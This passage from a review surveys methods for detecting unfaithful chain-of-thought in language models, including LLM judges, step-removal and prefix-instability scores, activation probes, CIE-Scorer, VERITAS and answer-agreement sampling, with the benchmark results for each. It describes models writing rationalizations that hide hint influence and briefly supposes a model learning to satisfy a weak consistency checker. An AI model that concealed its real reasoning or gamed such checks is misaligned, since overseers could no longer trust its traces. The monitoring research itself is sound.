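No automatic measure beat the baseline. Each of the last two columns contains only right answers or only wrong answers, so a signal can't do well there by predicting errors. The automatic measures had some value on right answers but did no better than chance on wrong ones, although the samples are too small to rule out a modest effect. Much of the result for unsupported steps comes from length, since the share of unsupported steps was close to chance even on right answers.

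The judge, GPT-4o-mini, did better than the baseline and kept some of its ability on wrong answers. Its AUROC fell only slightly in algebra, from 0.905 on right answers to 0.880 on wrong ones, but fell from 0.799 to 0.624 in logic. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so a current judge might well do better.

By the same counts, faithfulness reveals little about errors. A tool that reproduced the human faithfulness labels perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.66 for detecting wrong answers, because 55% of the wrong answers came with a faithful trace.

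The 69% is less certain than the difference between right and wrong answers. In an earlier version of the labels, 52% of unfaithful traces had wrong answers, which would lower the baseline to about 0.64. Angdembay and colleagues also acknowledge that the experts may have known which answers were right when they judged the traces. For 105 of the 514 traces in the wrong-answer group, the benchmark's software couldn't extract a final answer. The experts had labeled 80 of these traces faithful, so some of the supposed honest errors may be formatting problems or unfinished outputs.

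### Why the step-removal score runs backward

The step-removal score measures how much the probability of the final answer $a$ changes when one step disappears from the trace. With $T$ steps, and $r_{-i}$ for the trace without step $i$, it is

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\bigl|\,p(a \mid x, r) - p(a \mid x, r_{-i})\,\bigr|.$$

A high score is supposed to mean that the answer depends on the written steps, and so that the trace is faithful. As a measure of faithfulness, the score had an AUROC of 0.349, well below chance. Among correct answers, it averaged 0.230 for faithful traces and 0.405 for unfaithful ones.

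Angdembay and colleagues explain that a model that can really solve a problem doesn't need every step. If the probability of B is 0.99 with the whole trace and 0.97 with any one step missing, because the model can fill the gap, the score is 0.02. If another trace rationalizes a B that the model couldn't have worked out, and removing a step lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.60 on average, the score is 0.35. The rationalization therefore looks more faithful than the genuine solution.

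Prefix instability has the same problem. It measures how much the answer probabilities move as the trace grows. With $p_t(a)$ for the probability of answer $a$ after step $t$,

$$\mathrm{PI} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\sum_a \bigl|\,p_t(a) - p_{t-1}(a)\,\bigr|.$$

This is twice the average shift between neighboring points, and it equals 0.60 for the invented series of forced answers given earlier. Unfaithful traces tended to have higher values, so treating a high value as a sign of faithfulness, as intended, gave an AUROC of 0.374. The intended reading was that if the model uses the written steps to reach its answer, the probabilities should change as the trace proceeds.

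Both measures probably respond to how unsettled the answer is, which would explain why they work only on right answers, and in reverse. The model may have guessed or rationalized a right answer that shifts easily, whereas a wrong answer may be unsettled whether or not the trace is faithful. On wrong answers, the average step-removal scores were similar for faithful traces (0.371) and unfaithful ones (0.397), which fits this explanation. Liu and colleagues similarly found that answers were more often wrong when they depended more on supporting steps.

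Angdembay and colleagues tested whether the reversal holds without human labels by giving Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B mathematics problems. When a model got one wrong, they asked again, with the right answer included as a suggestion from the user. They kept the traces that reached this answer without mentioning the suggestion, 185 from Llama and 70 from Qwen, and compared them with traces for problems the models had solved unaided. The step-removal score was again reversed, with AUROCs of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen.

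This is weak confirmation, because removing a step should matter less on problems the model can already solve. It's also unclear how often the suggestion changed the answer. When Llama tried its 185 problems once more without the suggestion, it solved 59%. In many cases the model's answer was unsettled, and a second attempt might have been right anyway. A better test of both measures would compare only answers that the model rates as equally likely from the question alone.

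### What activations add

Angdembay and colleagues also trained probes on the models' activations at the end of each trace. On wrong answers, where the automatic measures failed, Llama's probe had an AUROC of about 0.67, while Qwen's 0.55 could be chance. On right answers, Qwen's probe reached 0.70, but Llama's result wasn't statistically reliable, partly because there were only 26 unfaithful traces. In both models, probes trained on right answers didn't work on wrong ones, and vice versa.

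The probe seems to capture information that the judge misses. On Llama's 144 wrong answers, the two scores were almost uncorrelated. The judge alone had an AUROC of 0.599 and the probe alone had 0.656, while averaging their scores gave 0.699.

Training data for such probes is hard to find. One shortcut is to give a model the right answer and tell it to write a convincing derivation. Probes could distinguish these traces from genuine solutions in all seven models tested, but Llama's probe failed on the human-labeled traces, scoring 0.43 on wrong answers and 0.56 on right ones. Llama's probe for the unmentioned suggestions did somewhat better on wrong answers, at 0.62. A detector that works on artificially produced unfaithful reasoning can therefore fail on unfaithful reasoning that arises without such prompting.

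A more elaborate detector, CIE-Scorer, compares the structure of the model's internal computation with that of the written reasoning. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, built it for Llama-3.1-8B. It works in four stages:

1. In each sentence, it selects a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed.
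2. It traces which internal features contributed to those tokens, and a small network condenses the resulting circuit into a list of numbers.
3. It builds one graph from these circuits and another from the average activations over each written sentence. In both graphs, links join successive sentences and sentences with similar content.
4. It measures the distance between the graphs, counting differences in both the sentences and the links, and calls a trace unfaithful if the distance is above a threshold.

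Selecting tokens makes the method practical because it traces 62% to 69% fewer tokens than an earlier method that traces them all. Post-hoc reasoning correlated mainly with differences between matched sentences (0.58), and spurious chains correlated mainly with differences in the links (0.61).

The paper reports better results than every method it compares against on the four question sets in FaithCoT-Bench. But the comparison leaves out the judge that assesses the whole trace, which was the best detector in the original benchmark. The table gives F1 scores for Llama's traces on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 combines the share of flagged traces that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful traces that the detector flags.

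| Questions | CIE-Scorer | Judge of single steps | Judge of the whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 60.8 | 59.4 | 77.7 |
| Misconceptions | 71.5 | 67.3 | 69.7 |
| Algebra | 72.8 | 70.3 | 67.8 |
| Biomedicine | 79.7 | 69.2 | 79.2 |

CIE-Scorer is slightly ahead on three sets and far behind on logic. The comparison is rough, because CIE-Scorer needs some traces for training and may have had a different test set. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about which results belong to algebra and which to biomedicine.

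It's also unclear whether a large distance means that the text differs from the computation. Both graphs come from the model's activations, and training pushes them apart for traces that humans labeled unfaithful. The system could learn any feature that correlates with those labels, including signs that the answer is wrong. The system also transferred poorly between algebra and the other subjects.

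The same worry applies to VERITAS, which Wang, He and colleagues (2026) describe in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*. VERITAS tracks how activations change across a model's layers and along the trace. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on faithful and unfaithful traces, was about 0.72 with Qwen3-4B and 0.70 with Llama across the same four question sets. Judging traces only by whether the answer is wrong gives about 0.70 when the sets are combined.

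VERITAS did better, at 0.85 and 0.88, on a separate set where predicting errors can't help, because every answer followed a misleading hint and was therefore wrong. However, a trace in that set counted as faithful if it acknowledged the hint, so the activations may simply reflect what the text already states.

### Tasks that reading the trace does not solve

A method that uses activations is worth using only if it finds something a good reader of the trace would miss. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues published nine tasks to test this, mostly on Qwen3-32B. They set most of the correct labels by running the model many times rather than relying on human opinion. They compared probes and a simple word-frequency classifier against GPT-5.2 as a judge, on both familiar data and data of a different kind. The probes and the classifier beat GPT-5.2 on six of the nine tasks.

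The clearest case was predicting whether the model would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. Probes had AUROCs above 0.90 on unfamiliar data. GPT-5.2 did worse than chance because it nearly always predicted that the model was about to stop.

In two other tasks, the judge had to decide whether something in the prompt had swayed the answer. One of these prompts included a Stanford professor's opinion. At first some of these opinions were wrong, and the judge could reach an AUROC above 0.96 largely by checking whether the answer was right, much the same shortcut as in FaithCoT-Bench. Ivanova and colleagues removed this shortcut by having the professor always give the right answer, which made the task harder. Without examples to learn from, GPT-5.2 scored 0.77 on familiar questions and 0.46 on an unfamiliar kind. This score is the success rate on swayed answers multiplied by the success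 rate on unswayed ones, so random guessing gives about 0.25.

In one experiment, a user stated an opinion about a moral dilemma. The unfamiliar test data replaced the dilemmas with comments that might or might not be sarcastic. On that data, answer entropy alone, measured along the reasoning trace, identified the swayed answers with an AUROC of 0.83. This is some of the best evidence that undisclosed influence goes with uncertainty. But the labels compared questions where the user's opinion often changed the answer with questions where it almost never did, so entropy may mainly show which questions were close calls.

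Another task supports this reading. Ivanova and colleagues took questions that the model usually answered one way but sometimes another, and tested whether entropy along the trace could identify the traces that led to the rarer answer. It did no better than chance, though it can help find questions the model answers inconsistently.

Estimating entropy from a partial trace was also difficult. On familiar questions, a probe explained 42% of the variation in entropy and GPT-5.2 explained about 25%. On new kinds of question, every method typically did worse than always guessing the average. Ivanova and colleagues suspect the estimates were on the wrong scale, because average entropy differed greatly between question sets. Anyone who can run the model can instead force answers from it and measure their entropy directly.

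### Locating the faulty step

A mismatch is of limited help in finding where reasoning went wrong. If the trace reaches the right conclusion but the final answer is wrong, the error occurred after that conclusion. If the final answer is right, the error is somewhere in the trace, but the mismatch doesn't show where.

Uncertainty doesn't reliably show where reasoning went wrong either. *InfoDensity* (2026) found the change in entropy at any single step too noisy to show whether that step was right. One reason, according to *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026), is that later wrong steps may follow confidently from an earlier mistake. That paper therefore looks only for the first wrong step, and suggests using a confidence score for the whole response to decide which traces to examine.

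The usual test is ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which a detector must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. As *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) explains, the score is the harmonic mean of the success rates on faulty and sound solutions, so a detector that never reports an error gets zero. The paper also distinguishes the step where an error becomes visible from the earlier step that caused it. A detector can't learn this task well only from knowing which final answers are right. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), the best system was trained at large scale on labels for individual steps.

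The first wrong step may not be the one that ruins the answer, because the model can still correct itself. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) looks for the point after which a trace no longer has a good chance of recovering. Let $V_t$ be the share of continuations from step $t$ that reach the right answer. The best chance still to come is

$$V^*_t = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'},$$

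and the critical step is the first at which $V^*_t$ is at or below a threshold. Suppose the shares after steps 0 to 5 are 0.6, 0.7, 0.1, 0.4, 0.05 and 0, and the threshold is 0.1. The share first drops to 0.1 at step 2, but it recovers to 0.4, so the critical step is step 4. Calculating this requires the right answer and many continuations, which makes it more useful for studying failures than for checking answers in ordinary use.

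### From a mismatch to a diagnosis

Results from separate experiments suggest a practical way to investigate a mismatch, but no one has tested it as a complete procedure.

1. Rule out an extraction error. Read the full output, check that the trace is complete, and compare the options by content as well as by letter.
2. Have the model answer again from the same trace at least ten times, at temperature 1 if the service allows it. If the answer comes directly after the trace, its token probabilities give the same information.
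3. Run the question again from the start about ten times, and record both the trace conclusion and the final answer of each run.

The results should resemble one of these patterns:

| New answers from the same trace | Fresh traces | Likely reading | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split between the trace conclusion and another answer | Most reach the same conclusion, but the answers still split | Unsettled answer | Remove any hint from the prompt and repeat; if the split remains, withhold the answer |
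| Nearly all follow the trace conclusion | Conclusions differ, and each answer follows its own trace | Competing lines of reasoning | Find where the traces part ways and check that step against an outside source |
| Nearly all repeat the mismatched answer | The same answer returns whatever the trace concludes | Fixed separation of trace and answer | Remove hints, ask without a trace, and change the question so that the answer should change |
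| Nearly all follow the trace conclusion | Conclusions and answers all agree | Settled answer, which may be right or a confident error | Verify it with a calculation, a source or a different model |

In the second and fourth rows, the original mismatch was probably an unlikely sample. Real results will often be mixed, and ten samples can all give the same answer even if the model occasionally gives a different one.

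An unsettled answer or competing lines of reasoning give reason to doubt the answer. A fixed separation gives reason to doubt that the trace explains the answer, but the answer may still be right, as it often was in Cao and colleagues' study. Anthropic's triangle problem probably fits this pattern, since the model derived 24 but had learned to answer 48. With the fourth pattern, running the model more times gives no further evidence of whether the answer is right.

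Some services hide the reasoning trace or don't let users continue from it. Their users can only rerun the whole question and count the final answers. If the answers vary, users can't tell from the counts whether the model followed different lines of reasoning or reached different answers from the same reasoning.

If mismatches affect 2% of answers, running ten fresh traces for each one adds about 20% to the compute needed to answer all the questions. But examining only mismatched answers would miss most errors, and perhaps even more in a model that has learned to satisfy a weak consistency checker.

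### Selective answering and repair

Disagreement between repeated answers catches more errors than mismatch does, and it doesn't require a reasoning trace. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) tested this signal in *When Models Hesitate*, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model responded to 130 prompts five times each at temperature 0.7. The prompts included grade-school mathematics, general-knowledge questions and instructions such as writing a sentence without digits. The researchers took the most common answer as the model's final answer.

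| Five answers | Cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 421 | 40 | 9.5% |
| Some disagreement | 99 | 61 | 61.6% |

If the system answers only when all five agree, it covers 81% of the cases and its accuracy rises from about 81% to 90.5%. It avoids 61 of the 101 errors but also withholds 38 right answers. In the 40 remaining errors, the model confidently gave the same wrong answer all five times. Disagreement multiplies the odds of an error by about 6.7, compared with 1.8 for the mismatch flag in Lin and colleagues' legal experiment, although the models and questions were very different.

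Arana and colleagues also tried to repair the doubtful answers by asking the model to reason step by step. Accuracy reportedly rose to 92.3% when they repaired only the cases with disagreement, and to 100% when they repaired every case. These figures are hard to believe because they imply that the new prompt corrected all 101 errors, including those of GPT-4o-mini, which had answered only 60% of the general-knowledge questions correctly. Arana and colleagues note that accuracy was already near its maximum in some settings, but this can't explain a perfect score in the others. A scoring error seems more likely.

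The token savings are also doubtful. Targeted repair used 737,865 tokens, 22% fewer than the 951,624 used to repair everything. If each repair used about the same number of tokens, the five initial samples account for some 688,000 tokens in both totals, and asking for step-by-step reasoning on every prompt from the start, with no sampling, would have used only about 264,000. Arana and colleagues agree that some of the gain may come from step-by-step reasoning rather than from choosing which answers to repair, and they leave the comparison that would separate the two effects to future work.
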